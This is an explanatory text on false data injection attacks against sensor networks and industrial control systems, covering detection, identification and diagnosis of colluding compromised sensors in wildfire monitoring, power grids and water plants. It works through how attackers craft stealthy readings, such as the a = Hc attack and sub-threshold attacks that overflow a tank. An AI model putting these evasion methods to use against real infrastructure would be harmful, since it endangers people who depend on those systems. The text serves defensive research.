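In the masked fire example, an attacker can benefit when the base station rejects readings that the attacker never altered. If the base station rejects readings that differ sharply from the rest, it will reject the two accurate readings above 70 °C and keep the three false ones.

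## Why consistent lies are hard to detect in a sensor network

Most methods for finding false sensor data look for readings that disagree with others, which researchers call measurements inspection. *Secure Multidimensional Queries in Tiered Sensor Networks* (2009) gives a simple version. The operator collects readings from a node's one-hop neighbours, those within direct radio range, and rejects the node's reading if it is inconsistent with theirs. The operator decides how much difference to allow for measurement errors and local conditions. The test needs a network dense enough for several nodes to observe every event.

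Comparing readings across nodes works against a single node that reports 140 °C on a cool afternoon. But real events also make readings disagree. *Outlier Detection Techniques for Wireless Sensor Networks* (Zhang, Meratnia and Havinga, 2010) lists events alongside noise, errors and attacks as possible sources of anomalous readings. According to Illiano, earlier work on measurements inspection assumed highly predictable patterns, which real events disrupt, and was not robust to collusion between nodes.

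Suppose the 25 nodes on the hillside form a five-by-five grid, so each node away from the edge has eight neighbours. If the base station accepts a reading only when most of the node's neighbours report something similar, a fire in the middle of the grid must reach at least six nodes, a node and five of its neighbours, before the base station accepts any hot reading. If the base station required only two similar neighbours, it could recognise a fire at three adjoining nodes. But three adjoining compromised nodes could then spoof a fire by confirming one another's readings.

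### False readings that leave no trace

A more exact test needs a model of how the readings are related. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, examined the model that control centres use to work out the condition of a power grid from its meters. The same equation applies to any network whose readings depend on a few unknown quantities in a known, linear way:

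y = Hx + a + e

Here y is the list of m readings, x is the list of n unknown quantities, called the state, and e is the random measurement error. H is a known matrix that describes how each reading depends on the state. The attack vector a lists what the attacker adds to each reading, so its entry for an uncompromised sensor is zero.

The control centre looks for the state that best fits the readings. If all the sensors are equally accurate, the usual least-squares estimate is

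x̂ = (HᵀH)⁻¹ Hᵀy

The control centre then calculates the residual, y − Hx̂, which is the difference between the actual readings and those the estimated state would produce. If the length of the residual, ‖y − Hx̂‖, exceeds a threshold τ, the control centre concludes that some readings are bad. When the errors are normally distributed, it can calculate the threshold that gives any chosen false positive rate.

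An attacker who knows H can choose any change c to the state and inject a = Hc. The readings become

y = Hx + Hc + e = H(x + c) + e

The estimate moves by exactly c. If y₀ and x̂₀ are the readings and estimate without the attack, the new residual is

(y₀ + Hc) − H(x̂₀ + c) = y₀ − Hx̂₀

The residual is unchanged, so the false readings pass the test whenever the original ones would have. They are also exactly what an uncompromised network would report if the state were x + c, so no other test based only on the readings and H can reveal the attack.

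Liu and colleagues point out that power engineers already had methods for handling several related bad measurements at once. Those methods all assumed that bad measurements enlarge the residual, which is false for this attack. A defender who knows something else about the state, such as its value a minute ago, might find the false state x + c implausible. However, a sudden change in the state doesn't prove an attack, because a real event such as a fire also causes one.

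### Five thermometers on a line

Suppose five thermometers stand in a row at positions 0 to 4, and the temperature varies linearly with position. The state is then the temperature at position 0 and the rise per step. The true temperatures are 20, 22, 24, 26 and 28 °C, and the thermometers have no measurement error. The table shows what an attacker can do with different numbers of compromised sensors.

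| Compromised positions | Readings at positions 0 to 4 (°C) | What the base station finds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20, 22, 24, 26, 28 | One line fits all five |
| 4 | 20, 22, 24, 26, 40 | The true line fits four |
| 3 and 4 | 20, 22, 24, 29, 34 | The true line and a false line fit three each |
| 2, 3 and 4 | 20, 22, 27, 32, 37 | A false line fits four |
| 1, 2, 3 and 4 | 20, 25, 30, 35, 40 | A false line fits all five |

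If the attacker controls three sensors or fewer, at least two honest ones remain, and the only straight line through both of their readings is the true one. The attacker therefore cannot put all five readings on a false line, so the base station can always detect that something is wrong. With four compromised sensors, the attacker can choose a false line that passes through the one honest reading. In the last row of the table, for example, a is (0, 3, 6, 9, 12), which is Hc for a state change of 0 °C at position 0 and 3 °C per step.

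Identifying the sensors responsible is harder. If one sensor is compromised, the true line fits at least four readings, while any false line fits at most two, the false reading and one honest one. If two are compromised, a false line may fit as many readings as the true one. In the third row, the false readings could be those at positions 3 and 4 or those at 0 and 1, and the readings alone don't show which. So the base station can always detect false values from up to three compromised sensors, but it can always identify the source only when one sensor is compromised.

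The tie requires the two compromised sensors to collude. If they had reported 60 and 5 °C instead, no false line would have fitted three readings, and the base station could have identified both sensors as compromised. With three colluding sensors, the false line in the fourth row fits four readings, so the most natural rule, blaming as few sensors as possible, leads the base station to blame the honest sensor at position 0.

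An older method used in power grids divides each measurement's residual by its expected size, removes the measurement with the largest result, and repeats. In the third row, the best-fitting line gives residuals of 1.2, −0.3, −1.8, −0.3 and 1.2. The largest belongs to the middle sensor, both before and after the division. That sensor is not compromised, and its reading fits both the true line and the false one. Removing it does not help, because the sensors at the two ends then tie for the next removal, and only one of them is compromised. Liu and colleagues describe this as a known weakness of the method, since related bad measurements can give a good measurement the largest residual.

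Measurement errors make small attacks harder to detect. If each thermometer has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5 °C and the base station accepts a 5% false positive rate, the threshold for the length of the residual is about 1.4. A false reading at position 4 must be off by about 2.2 °C to exceed this threshold by itself. Collusion helps the attacker even when it does not remove the residual completely. Adding 6 °C at position 4 gives a residual of length 3.8, but also adding 3 °C at position 3 reduces it to 2.5.

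### The gap between detecting and identifying

Secure state estimation is the study of how to work out a system's state when an attacker controls some of its sensors. Its general rule for the linear model, ignoring measurement errors, has two parts:

- The defender can always detect an attack on k sensors if the readings still determine the state after the removal of any k sensors.
- The defender can always identify the false readings from k sensors if the readings still determine the state after the removal of any 2k sensors.

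Detection works because the honest readings determine the true state, so no false state can fit all the readings. For identification, if two states each fit the readings from all but k sensors, then setting aside at most 2k sensors leaves only readings that fit both states. If those remaining readings determine the state, the two states must be the same. Once the defender knows the true state, any reading that does not fit it is false.

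Two thermometers are enough to determine a line. The base station can detect three compromised sensors because removing any three of the five leaves two. It can identify only one, because identification requires that the remaining thermometers still determine a line after removing any set of twice as many sensors as are compromised. Identifying two would therefore require removing any four, and the one thermometer left could not determine a line.

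The rule can also be expressed as a distance d, the smallest number of sensors whose readings differ between two different states. The defender can always detect up to d − 1 compromised sensors and identify up to (d − 1)/2, rounded down. In the thermometer example, d is 4, because two different lines agree at no more than one of the five positions.

Error-correcting codes follow the same formula, and in the earlier example of sending every bit three times, d is 3. Tramèr compared codes with the step from ε to ε/2 in image detection. The comparison with thermometers is not in his paper but follows from the mathematics, with the number of changed readings replacing the size of the change to an image. In all three cases, correction is harder than detection because it requires that changes to two different valid possibilities never produce the same result.

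The comparison has limits. The designer of a code can choose messages that are far apart, but the distance between two sets of sensor readings depends largely on the physical process. A base station with an accurate H can determine exactly which readings are valid, but nobody can write down such a rule for photographs of cats.

Finding the compromised sensors can also take a lot of computation. With 100 sensors, there are about 75 million possible sets of five, so checking each one quickly becomes impractical as the numbers grow. Tramèr's construction of a classifier from a detector has a similar problem. A common shortcut, known as the Lasso, estimates the state and the attack together by minimising

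½‖y − Hx − a‖² + λ Σᵢ|aᵢ|

The second term penalises large attacks and tends to set most of the aᵢ to zero, and λ controls the penalty's strength. This suits an attacker who controls only a few sensors. Cilia (2025) notes in *Observer-based secure state estimation for multi-agents systems subjected to adversial sensor attacks* that this assumption is a working hypothesis that makes the problem tractable, not an inherent property of attacks.

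Steiner justifies a similar assumption on the grounds that each node takes effort to compromise, which is convincing if an attacker has to physically tamper with each one. But Illiano and Lupu's survey also lists malware as a way to compromise sensors, and malware that works on one node may work on every node with the same software.

### Events that only a few sensors observe

Adding sensors does not necessarily make d larger. If the temperature on the five-by-five hillside always formed a flat slope, two different slopes could agree along at most one line of five nodes, so an attacker would have to compromise at least 20 nodes to fake a slope undetected. But a fire may heat only three nodes and leave the other 22 unchanged. A model that includes such fires must treat the hillside as valid both with and without one, so d is at most 3, and three colluding nodes can fake a small fire undetected.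 Adding nodes elsewhere would not help, because they would correctly report the same temperatures with or without the fire.

Power grids show the same effect on a much larger scale. Liu and colleagues simulated attacks on standard test grids with between 9 and 300 buses, the junctions where power lines meet. The largest grid had 1,122 meters, and an attacker usually had to compromise only ten of them to change the estimate of one chosen quantity by a specific amount. A meter's reading depends mostly on nearby conditions, so a change in one part of the grid affects only a few meters. For that grid, d is therefore at most 10, and no test of the readings alone is guaranteed to detect ten colluding meters or to identify five.

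The attacker must know the grid's configuration, which is normally hard to obtain, and must alter the right meters before the control centre uses their readings. Liu and colleagues used a simplified linear description of the grid. Their attack would leave a small residual wherever the real grid differs from that description, but honest readings would too.

Masked events cause a different problem. In the earlier example, a fire reached five nodes and the attacker kept three of them at 31 °C. If the base station is programmed to expect such a fire to heat all five nodes, it can detect that some readings are false. But three readings must be false if there is a fire, and only two if there isn't. A base station that chooses the explanation with the fewest false readings will report no fire and treat the two accurate readings as false.

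An attacker can also mask an event without making the readings consistent. López-Valcarce and Romero studied a detector that tests for a smooth pattern, such as one from a chemical spill, across a sensor field. It compares the strength of the smooth part of the readings with the strength of the rest, which it treats as noise. The attacker cannot cancel the pattern without knowing its exact form, so they add false data with no smooth part, the opposite of a = Hc. The detector counts this data as noise, and the real pattern no longer stands out against it.

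In one simulation, 22 compromised sensors out of 400 pushed the probability of detecting the event towards zero as the false data grew stronger. The attack needs more compromised sensors than there are unknown quantities in the smooth pattern, which had 20. The attack leaves a large residual, so a defender who knew the normal noise level could notice it, but the detector had to estimate that level from the same readings the attacker had altered.

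### Estimates that resist collusion

Radio transmissions drain a node's battery, so many networks combine readings before anyone examines them. The simplest method is to average them, but *Secure Data Aggregation Technique for Wireless Sensor Networks* (Rezvani, Ignjatovic and colleagues, 2013) warns that averaging is highly vulnerable to compromised nodes. If 24 nodes report 30 °C and one reports 1,280 °C, the average is 80 °C. A limit on plausible temperatures would stop that reading, but several compromised nodes could produce the same average with less extreme values.

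Wagner's *Resilient Aggregation in Sensor Networks* examines more resilient ways to combine readings and proposes a mathematical framework for judging them. One alternative to the average is the median, the middle value when the readings are in order. As long as fewer than half of the readings are false, the median stays within the range of the genuine ones.

More elaborate methods try to estimate which sensors to trust. Iterative filtering starts with the average, gives more weight to sensors whose readings are close to it, recalculates the average with those weights, and repeats. It works well when faulty sensors are wrong independently of one another, but an attacker who controls several sensors can exploit it by coordinating their readings. Suppose three sensors at the same spot correctly report 30 °C and two compromised ones report 110 and 50 °C. The average of all five is 50 °C, which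 matches one of the compromised sensors. If the weights are inversely proportional to the squared distance from the average, that sensor gets nearly all of the weight and the estimate stays at 50 °C, even though the median is 30 °C.

The median works directly only if all the sensors should report the same value. When sensors are in different places, the defender first uses past data to convert each of the other sensors' readings into a prediction for the sensor being tested. The defender then combines these predictions using a robust method and compares the result with the sensor's own report.

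Illiano and Lupu designed their event detection algorithm to build estimates that resist several compromised sensors, even when those sensors collude. They developed a procedure to adapt it to different applications and tested it on three datasets from separate sensor deployments. In those tests, they found trade-offs that depend on the application when designing such algorithms.

Any such estimate involves a trade-off in how many other sensors to use. If it takes the median of predictions from the three nearest nodes, an attacker who controls two of them controls the result. With nine nodes, the attacker needs five. But the more distant nodes may be outside a small fire. If a node and two of its three nearest neighbours are in the fire, the median of the three predictions is hot and agrees with the node's reading. If those two are the only ones of its nearest nine in the fire, the median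 of the nine is cool, and the base station flags a genuine reading as suspicious. A dense forest network can use many nearby sensors, but a patient monitor has only a handful.

Later work by Illiano and colleagues deals with events and collusion together by using wavelets, which break a pattern down into variations at different scales.

### A recent detector and its colluding attackers

*A Framework for Detecting False Data Injection Attacks* (2024) describes a detector for large networks that requires no physical model such as H. It works in four steps:

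1. Use past data to divide the sensors into groups whose readings tend to rise and fall together.
2. Predict each sensor's next readings from its own past, and calculate how the correlation between each pair in a group should change over time.
3. Calculate how the correlation actually changed, and call the pair consistent if the two patterns are similar enough.
4. Hold a vote within each group, and flag a sensor if fewer than half of its trusted neighbours are consistent with it.

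The tests used hourly electricity demand from US regions, with 100 experiments for each type of attack. In the simplest attack, one sensor's readings rose at random by 50%, and the detector caught at least 99% of cases with almost no false positives. It did equally well when one sensor's readings rose slowly and kept their usual daily pattern. An older correlation method also caught nearly all of the slow attacks eventually, but it flagged up to 14% of uncompromised sensors. In one example, it flagged nothing for 66 hours and then flagged two uncompromised sensors along with the compromised one, because its baseline for normal behaviour already included false readings.

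The tests also included collusion, in which the attacker learned how two sensors' readings were related and raised both together so that they stayed consistent. The detector still caught at least 95% of these attacks, with false positives of at most 3%, compared with up to 19% for the older method. In the published example, the two sensors belonged to a group of seven, so the five uncompromised sensors outnumbered them. Performance fell as the number of colluding sensors grew, and the method fails once they make up more than half of a group.

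This is a better test than many earlier detectors had, but the attacker was not fully adaptive. The attacker made the two compromised sensors agree with each other but did not try to keep them consistent with the other five. An attacker who knew about the vote would try to make the false readings consistent with enough of those five to win it. The paper also suggests choosing the consistency threshold by trying several on the test data and keeping the best, which can make the reported rates better than they would be on new data.

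Relying on correlations creates another weakness, because the correlation between two series stays the same when one is multiplied by a positive constant. If an attacker raised every reading from one meter by 20%, the correlations would change only in periods that included the start of the attack. After that they would look normal, although the meter was still overstating demand. One compromised sensor would be enough, because the vote compares patterns of change in the readings and ignores their size.

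The tests covered only attacks, and *A Framework for Detecting False Data Injection Attacks* states that its method is not designed to distinguish attacks from natural anomalies or disruptive events. The low false positive rates therefore do not show how often the method would flag an uncompromised meter after a local power cut or a sudden factory closure.

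## Detection, characterisation and diagnosis of spoofed and masked events

An operator who learns that some readings are false still has to work out which sensors to distrust, and whether to send a technician or start a security investigation. In *Don't fool me!* (2017), Illiano and colleagues separate detection, characterisation and diagnosis. Detection means deciding whether a set of readings contains an anomaly, characterisation means identifying the sensors responsible, and diagnosis means deciding whether each of them is faulty or malicious. Steiner, who worked with Illiano on combining this method with other checks, describes the steps in his thesis and reports how many malicious sensors they find.

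Each task can fail even if the one before it succeeds. In the example of the five thermometers, when three sensors colluded, the base station detected that some readings were false but attributed them to a sensor that was reporting correctly. A sensor that did send false readings may be broken rather than compromised. Steiner notes that most methods of measurements inspection have no diagnosis step, so their users can't tell whether an intruder or a fault such as a flat battery caused the false readings.

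### Comparing variation at two scales

The detection step compares readings from different places. Comparing each sensor's readings with its own past readings would be simpler, but an attacker who had compromised one sensor could raise its readings slowly enough to look normal. To keep a false reading consistent with the neighbouring sensors, the attacker may have to compromise those too. Steiner gives this as the reason for focusing on differences between locations.

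Both real fires and false readings can create large differences between neighbouring sensors. A fire also creates large differences between whole areas because its heat spreads, while a single false reading mostly affects the comparison with its immediate neighbours. Illiano and colleagues therefore compare the variation that a reading introduces in a small neighbourhood with the variation across larger ones. The test sets no upper limit on the temperature itself.

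They separate the scales with a wavelet transform, which breaks a set of readings down into variations over short and long distances. The simplest version is the Haar transform. For two neighbouring readings a and b, it calculates

s = (a + b)/√2 and d = (a − b)/√2

The d values are the fine-scale coefficients, which measure how much the two sensors in each pair differ. Applying the same formulas to neighbouring s values gives the coefficients at the next scale, which measure how much one pair differs from the next. Dividing by √2 keeps the sum of the squares unchanged, so the coefficients at different scales are comparable.

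Suppose eight sensors stand in a line and a fire burns near the middle. They report 20, 25, 35, 50, 52, 36, 26 and 20 °C. The fine-scale coefficients are −3.5, −10.6, 11.3 and 4.2, and those at the next scale are −20 and 21. Ignoring signs, the largest fine-scale coefficient is about 0.54 times the largest at the next scale.

Now suppose there is no fire, but the fifth sensor falsely reports 60 °C while the others report 20 °C. The largest fine coefficient is 40/√2, or about 28.3, and the largest at the next scale is 20. Their ratio is about 1.41, so a detector that flagged ratios above 1 would accept the readings from the fire and flag the false reading.

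A fixed limit on the difference between neighbours could not do this reliably. If the fire raised every temperature three times as much, the hottest sensor would report 116 °C and one of its neighbours 68 °C. That 48 °C difference is larger than the 40 °C difference caused by the false reading, but the fire's ratio would still be 0.54.

This ratio is an illustration, not the statistic Illiano and colleagues use. Their method learns how variations at different scales are related in a particular network, because the relationship depends on the physical process, the surroundings and where the sensors are. Used as a test, the ratio would also cause constant false alarms in calm weather. If all eight sensors measured the same temperature with independent, normally distributed errors of the same typical size, the ratio would exceed 1 two times out of three. A practical test has to ignore differences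 no larger than ordinary measurement error.

### What collusion does to the test

The result can also depend on how the sensors are paired. The fifth and sixth sensors form one pair, so if both falsely report 60 °C, their difference is zero and the false readings do not show up at the fine scale. Shifting the pairs by one sensor puts these two sensors in different pairs and pairs the last sensor with the first. The table gives the ratio for both pairings.

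| Situation | Readings (°C) | Original pairs | Shifted pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real fire | 20, 25, 35, 50, 52, 36, 26, 20 | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| One false reading | 20, 20, 20, 20, 60, 20, 20, 20 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Two equal false readings | 20, 20, 20, 20, 60, 60, 20, 20 | 0 | 1.41 |
| Three false readings in the shape of a fire | 20, 20, 20, 40, 60, 40, 20, 20 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Real fire, one sensor falsified | 20, 25, 35, 50, 20, 36, 26, 20 | 0.57 | 1.93 |
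| Real fire, two sensors falsified | 20, 25, 35, 35, 35, 36, 26, 20 | 0.34 | 0.64 |

A detector that used both pairings would catch the two equal readings, but not the three that imitate a fire, because their ratio of 0.47 is lower than the real fire's highest ratio. Raising those three readings to 65, 110 and 65 °C would leave the ratio unchanged and satisfy the earlier rule that three neighbouring sensors must exceed 60 °C.

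The last two rows show masked events. An attacker who controls only the hottest sensor and reports 20 °C leaves a gap in the middle of the fire, which the shifted pairs reveal. An attacker who controls the two hottest sensors can report 35 °C from both and pass the test. The fire then appears as a patch of warm air no hotter than 36 °C.

Steiner argues that an attacker who keeps the false readings below the detection threshold cannot do much damage, such as spoofing a fire. The table shows that this holds only if enough honest sensors are close enough to the false event to contradict it. Steiner says the number required depends on the network, the physical process and the kind of false data.

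A real fire that has reached only one sensor would produce the same readings as a single spoofed sensor, so the illustrative test would flag it too. The ratio would fall as the fire spread to neighbouring sensors, but a fire service most wants to know about a fire while it is small. Placing the sensors closer together would help, since even a small fire would then reach several of them.

The base station can run Illiano and colleagues' test on readings it already receives, so the sensors don't have to send extra data. The computation grows as N log N, where N is the number of measurements, which is only slightly faster than linear growth.

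### From an anomaly to a list of suspects

Once the base station has detected an anomaly, it has to find the sensors that caused it. Because colluding sensors can support one another, Illiano and colleagues assess sensors in groups. Steiner describes three steps:

1. **Grouping.** The base station puts sensors together if they lie in an area where the readings follow the same spatial pattern. Two sensors whose readings both rise consistently would belong to the same group, for example.
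2. **Conflict solving.** It uses the anomalies from the detection step to find groups that contradict one another, and decides which groups are responsible.
3. **Group filtering.** It removes borderline sensors from the groups it has blamed, meaning those whose readings neither support nor contradict the group's pattern.

In the spoofed fire on the hillside, three neighbouring sensors falsely reported 64, 67 and 71 °C while the other 22 reported about 30 °C. The three would probably form one group, with readings that agree with one another but differ sharply from those of the sensors just outside it. Grouping makes this agreement a disadvantage for the attackers, because blaming the group exposes all three sensors together.

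The masked fire is harder to diagnose. Three compromised sensors reported 31 °C, close to the readings of the 20 uncompromised sensors that the fire had not reached. Grouping by temperature alone would put all 23 together and make the two uncompromised hot sensors look compromised. Illiano and colleagues instead group sensors by how their readings affect the measurements around them. This might distinguish the three false readings from the other cool ones, because only the false ones come from places where the fire should have raised the temperature.

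Choosing the responsible group is the critical step. Always blaming the smaller group would work for the spoofed fire but not for the masked one. It would also fail whenever the attacker controlled most of the sensors, as in one of Steiner's tests.

Group filtering protects honest sensors near an attack. Suppose an honest sensor beside the three false ones is in direct sunlight and reports 42 °C. The grouping step might include it with the hot sensors, although its reading is little evidence of a fire. Filtering it out of the group avoids wrongly flagging it as compromised, but filtering can also remove a compromised sensor whose false readings are only slightly too high.

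Steiner says that the method is very good at separating genuine readings from malicious ones, but that it cannot detect that an attacker has modified a sensor's software if the sensor's readings are still accurate. An attacker could keep such sensors in reserve, and the method could identify them only after they began to send false data.

### Telling malice from a fault

The diagnosis step examines the sensors that the characterisation step identified as giving false readings. According to Steiner, it checks them for characteristics typical of faulty sensors to infer whether each is more likely to be faulty or malicious. For instance, a thermometer stuck at 31 °C reports the same value day and night, while a drifting one gradually departs from its neighbours' readings, whatever the weather. If the false readings of a group of sensors rise together in the shape of a fire, independent faults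 are an unlikely explanation.

These signs are less reliable when the attacker knows about them. Illiano and Lupu warned in their survey that colluding sensors can imitate failures. This is much more useful for masking a fire than for spoofing one, because a spoofed fire needs readings that look like a fire rather than a broken thermometer. To mask a fire, the attacker only needs the sensors not to report it. Three sensors stuck at 31 °C would do that, and the operator might list them for repair.

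Independent faults can also look like an attack. If water gets into several nodes of the same design during a storm, they may all start reporting similar wrong values. Their agreement would suggest collusion, although the cause is a shared weakness in the casing.

The earlier example, in which an attacker lights a match next to a sensor, fits neither diagnosis because the sensor is neither faulty nor compromised. Measurements inspection can expose this attack because the heated air produces a reading that conflicts with those of nearby sensors. Steiner leaves such physical attacks out of his tests and considers only attackers who change the software.

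### Fewer than half of the culprits

To identify a malicious sensor, all three tasks have to succeed. Steiner writes the true positive rate of the whole process as a product of probabilities:

TPR = P(anomaly detected) × P(sensor blamed, if detected) × P(judged malicious, if blamed)

If detection, characterisation and diagnosis had hypothetical success rates of 99%, 60% and 80%, the process would identify 0.99 × 0.60 × 0.80, or about 48%, of malicious sensors. Improving detection to 100% would raise that by only about half a percentage point.

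A false positive here is an honest sensor that the process calls malicious. This can happen because the base station detects an anomaly when there is no attack, or because it correctly detects an attack and then blames the wrong sensor. The chance that detection triggers in a given round of readings is

P(trigger) = P(attack) × P(trigger, if attack) + P(no attack) × P(trigger, if no attack)

Steiner assumes an attack in 1% of rounds and says the false positive rate of detection is about the same. If that rate is exactly 1% and detection catches 99% of attacks, P(trigger) is 0.0099 + 0.0099, or about 2%. Half of all triggers then occur during real attacks, and the other half are false alarms. Perfect detection would eliminate the false alarms, but honest sensors could still be blamed for a real attack.

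Steiner interpolated the experimental curves in *Don't fool me!* to estimate the overall rates for a network of 200 sensors, of which 50, 100 or 150 were malicious. He estimated that the method could identify about 40% of the malicious sensors while accusing almost no honest ones.

Accepting more false positives did not help much. The true positive rate levelled off at around 50%, and the limit was lower when more sensors were malicious. The method reached its highest true positive rate only when the false positive rate was close to 100%, so finding the last few identifiable malicious sensors would also mean flagging nearly every honest one.

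At that setting, the method does worse than random guessing. Flagging a randomly chosen 95% of all sensors would catch about 95% of the malicious ones, but this method catches about half. This could happen if the base station blames the honest side of a conflict, because it then accuses many honest sensors and clears the malicious ones as a group. Steiner attributes the limit to the method's cautious assessment of groups, and says that the same caution keeps false positives near zero when the method finds about 40% of the culprits.

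### A simulated wildfire attack

Steiner also ran the method in five-hour network simulations, again with 200 sensors, of which 50, 100 or 150 were malicious. Each sensor sent a temperature to the base station about every four minutes. The attacker replaced the malicious sensors' readings with higher ones to spoof a wildfire. Steiner used simulated data because existing datasets contain no attacks this sophisticated.

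The attack from *Don't fool me!* was designed to avoid detection by minimising the highest expected correlation between any compromised sensor and any honest one. Suppose two thermometers ten metres apart normally report almost the same temperature. If an attacker compromises only one, a large false increase will be obvious by comparison with the other. An attacker who controls both has more freedom if the nearest honest sensor is on the far side of a ridge, because readings from the two sides often differ anyway.

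The base station detected the anomaly in all three cases. It took 28 rounds of readings when 50 or 100 sensors were malicious, and 10 rounds when 150 were. At four minutes a round, that is nearly two hours in the first two cases and 40 minutes in the third. A fire service could not wait two hours to find out whether a reported fire was real, so detection this slow would be more useful for finding a compromised network than for preventing the first false alarm.

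Over the five hours with 50 malicious sensors, the method wrongly flagged about 15% of the 150 honest sensors (22 or 23) at least once. Steiner counts true positives the same way, so a malicious sensor counts as identified if the method flags it at least once in the five hours. Even so, he summarises the method's accuracy as close to 50%.

The malicious sensors continued to send false data after the method identified them. An operator would normally disconnect them or ignore their readings, and Steiner expects that this would make the remaining malicious sensors easier to find because they would have fewer others to collude with. If each pass found 40% of those remaining, three passes would reduce 100 malicious sensors to about 22. This estimate is optimistic, since the sensors that escape the first pass are probably the hardest to identify, and removing honest sensors by mistake would leave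 less evidence for the next pass.

Illiano and colleagues report a significant improvement over earlier methods on both simulated and real measurements. Illiano writes in his thesis that the tests used automated attacks designed to evade detection. This makes the results more informative than they would be with random false values. But minimising correlation with uncompromised sensors is a general strategy, and an attacker who knew the exact wavelet test could search for readings that just pass it. Steiner's simulation covers only a spoofed fire, so its rates may not apply to masked fires.

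### Why finding the culprits is harder

Detection means determining whether anything is wrong in the network, and a conflict anywhere can be enough to show that. Characterisation means determining which sensors are reporting false data. Suppose the first four of eight sensors in a line report 20 °C and the other four report 60 °C. If real temperatures never change that sharply between neighbouring sensors, the base station can be sure that something is wrong. But it cannot tell from this conflict alone whether the second four are faking a fire or the first four are hiding one.

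Additional honest sensors can settle the question if they are placed where the two explanations predict different readings. Steiner says that characterisation needs a larger number of honest sensors than detection to be equally successful. This is consistent with the gap between detection and identification in the previous section's linear model.

In the simulated attack, detection took 28 rounds with 100 malicious sensors and 10 with 150, but Steiner's estimated limit on identification was lower with 150. A larger attack can be easier to detect yet leave less evidence from honest sensors to identify the malicious ones.

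An operator can deal with this by accusing only the most likely culprits. Steiner argues that the malicious sensors left in the network then have to bring their readings closer to the truth or risk exposure, which makes the attack less effective. The operator could also treat the result as a list of competing explanations. In the example with eight sensors, the base station would report that one of the two halves is malicious, and somebody would inspect a sensor from each half. *Unity is strength!* (Illiano, Steiner and Lupu, 2017) uses attestation for these checks, so that nobody has to visit the sensors.

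*A Novel Diagnosis Scheme against Collusive False Data Injection Attack* (2023) takes another approach, adding devices called watchdogs to the network to help identify compromised sensors. The paper calls this identification "diagnosis", while Illiano and colleagues call it characterisation. The scheme predicts each sensor's current reading from its past ones, and uses these predictions and principal component analysis to judge whether two adjacent sensors are consistent. Each watchdog compares the pairs within its radio range and sends the results to the base station, which combines them to identify the abnormal sensors. In simulations, the scheme had a higher probability of identifying them correctly.

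The idea comes from fault diagnosis in computer systems, where comparing components in pairs can reveal which have failed. Suppose five sensors are in a line, and the watchdogs find every adjacent pair consistent except the second and third. This divides the sensors into a group of two and a group of three. If uncompromised neighbours always agree with each other and never with a compromised sensor, and at most two sensors are compromised, the base station can conclude that the first two are compromised. But if the last three are compromised and coordinate their false readings, the comparisons can look the same, and the base station will wrongly identify the first two as compromised.

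## How much an undetected attacker can do, and when to run a costlier check

A detection rate does not show how much harm the missed attacks do. Suppose one detector catches 99% of attacks on a water tank, but an attacker who knows about it can still make the tank overflow. Another catches 90%, but no attacker can shift the water level by more than two centimetres without triggering the detector. An operator worried about flooding should choose the second detector.

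*Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, 2016) proposes judging detectors by how much damage an attacker can do without raising an alarm. The attacker is assumed to have compromised a sensor, or an actuator such as a pump, and to know the test, the threshold and the defender's model of the process. This attacker always keeps the suspicion score below the threshold, so the true positive rate is zero by definition. An ROC curve doesn't help either, because it is computed from the same attacks at every threshold, while this attacker designs a new attack whenever the operator changes the threshold.

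### Damage against false alarms

The measure compares the average time between false alarms with the largest deviation per unit of time that an undetected attack can cause in something the operator cares about, such as a water level. The average time between false alarms is the length of an attack-free test divided by the number of alarms during it. Of two detectors with the same time between false alarms, the better one allows less deviation.

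The average time between false alarms is easier to interpret than a false positive rate. At a rate of 0.1%, a detector that decides every second raises a false alarm about every 17 minutes, while one that decides every ten minutes raises one about every seven days.

Urbina and colleagues use the measure to compare two kinds of test. Both start from the residual rₖ, the difference between the reading at time k and the model's prediction for it. A stateless test raises an alarm whenever a single residual reaches the threshold τ. A stateful test also remembers earlier residuals. The version they use, called CUSUM, keeps a running total that starts at zero:

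Sₖ₊₁ = max(0, Sₖ + |rₖ| − δ)

It raises an alarm when S exceeds τ. The engineer sets the allowance δ slightly above the usual size of the residual, so that S stays near zero in normal operation.

Against a stateless test, the attacker can add an error of almost τ to every reading. Against CUSUM, the attacker can make one large change that brings S up to τ, but can then add only δ per reading. For example, suppose a model predicts each level of a tank from the last reported one, and there is no measurement noise. If a stateless test has a threshold of 3 cm, 20 false readings can move the reported level by almost 60 cm. If CUSUM has a threshold of 6 cm and an allowance of 0.2 cm, 20 false readings can move it by 10 cm, with 6.2 cm from the first and 0.2 cm from each of the other 19.

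Most of the earlier detectors that Urbina and colleagues surveyed used stateless tests. Stateful tests allowed less damage at the same false alarm rate in a laboratory plant, in data from a working water utility and in simulations of a power grid. In the grid simulations, stateless tests did better only at settings that produced a false alarm every two or three seconds.

### Tests on water and power systems

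The laboratory plant was a room-sized water treatment system in which one stage added hydrochloric acid to keep the pH near 7. Water with a pH below 5 damages the filters and pipes. In their first tests, Urbina and colleagues sent falsely high pH readings so that the pump kept adding acid, and in another attack they made the pump ignore commands to stop. The stateful test caught every attack they tried, which would normally count as a perfect result.

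They then designed attacks to stay below the threshold. Against a linear model of the process, an undetected attacker could push the pH below 5 in less than three minutes. Against a more complex nonlinear model, the attacker needed more than five minutes, but no model could prevent the attack indefinitely. The settings in this comparison also produced a false alarm at least every two minutes or so, which few operators would accept.

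The results for a water tank were more encouraging. The tank's controller closes the inlet when the reported level reaches 0.8 m, and the tank overflows at 1.1 m. An attacker who starts when the level is 0.5 m can cause an overflow by making the reported level rise half as fast as the real one, because the real level then rises 0.6 m while the reported one rises 0.3 m. A stateless test could prevent this only with a threshold so low that it caused many false alarms. A stateful test prevented it with an average of 170 minutes between false alarms. That average is rough because the attack-free run lasted eight hours and so included only about three false alarms.

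For the water utility, Urbina and colleagues used recorded network traffic from more than 100 controllers. Some detectors predict each signal only from its own past values. Adding a second, closely correlated signal to the prediction reduced the deviation an undetected attacker could cause, as long as the attacker controlled only one of the two signals. Comparing neighbouring thermometers helps a wildfire network for the same reason.

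In the grid simulations, damage also depended on the equipment under attack. The attacker manipulated generator controls to move the grid's frequency away from its 60 Hz target. A controller that responded only to the current error left the frequency far from 60 Hz. One that also responded to the accumulated error restored it, although the temporary deviation could still be large. A sudden deviation of more than 0.5 Hz can permanently damage generators, so an operator who measured only the final deviation would underestimate the danger.

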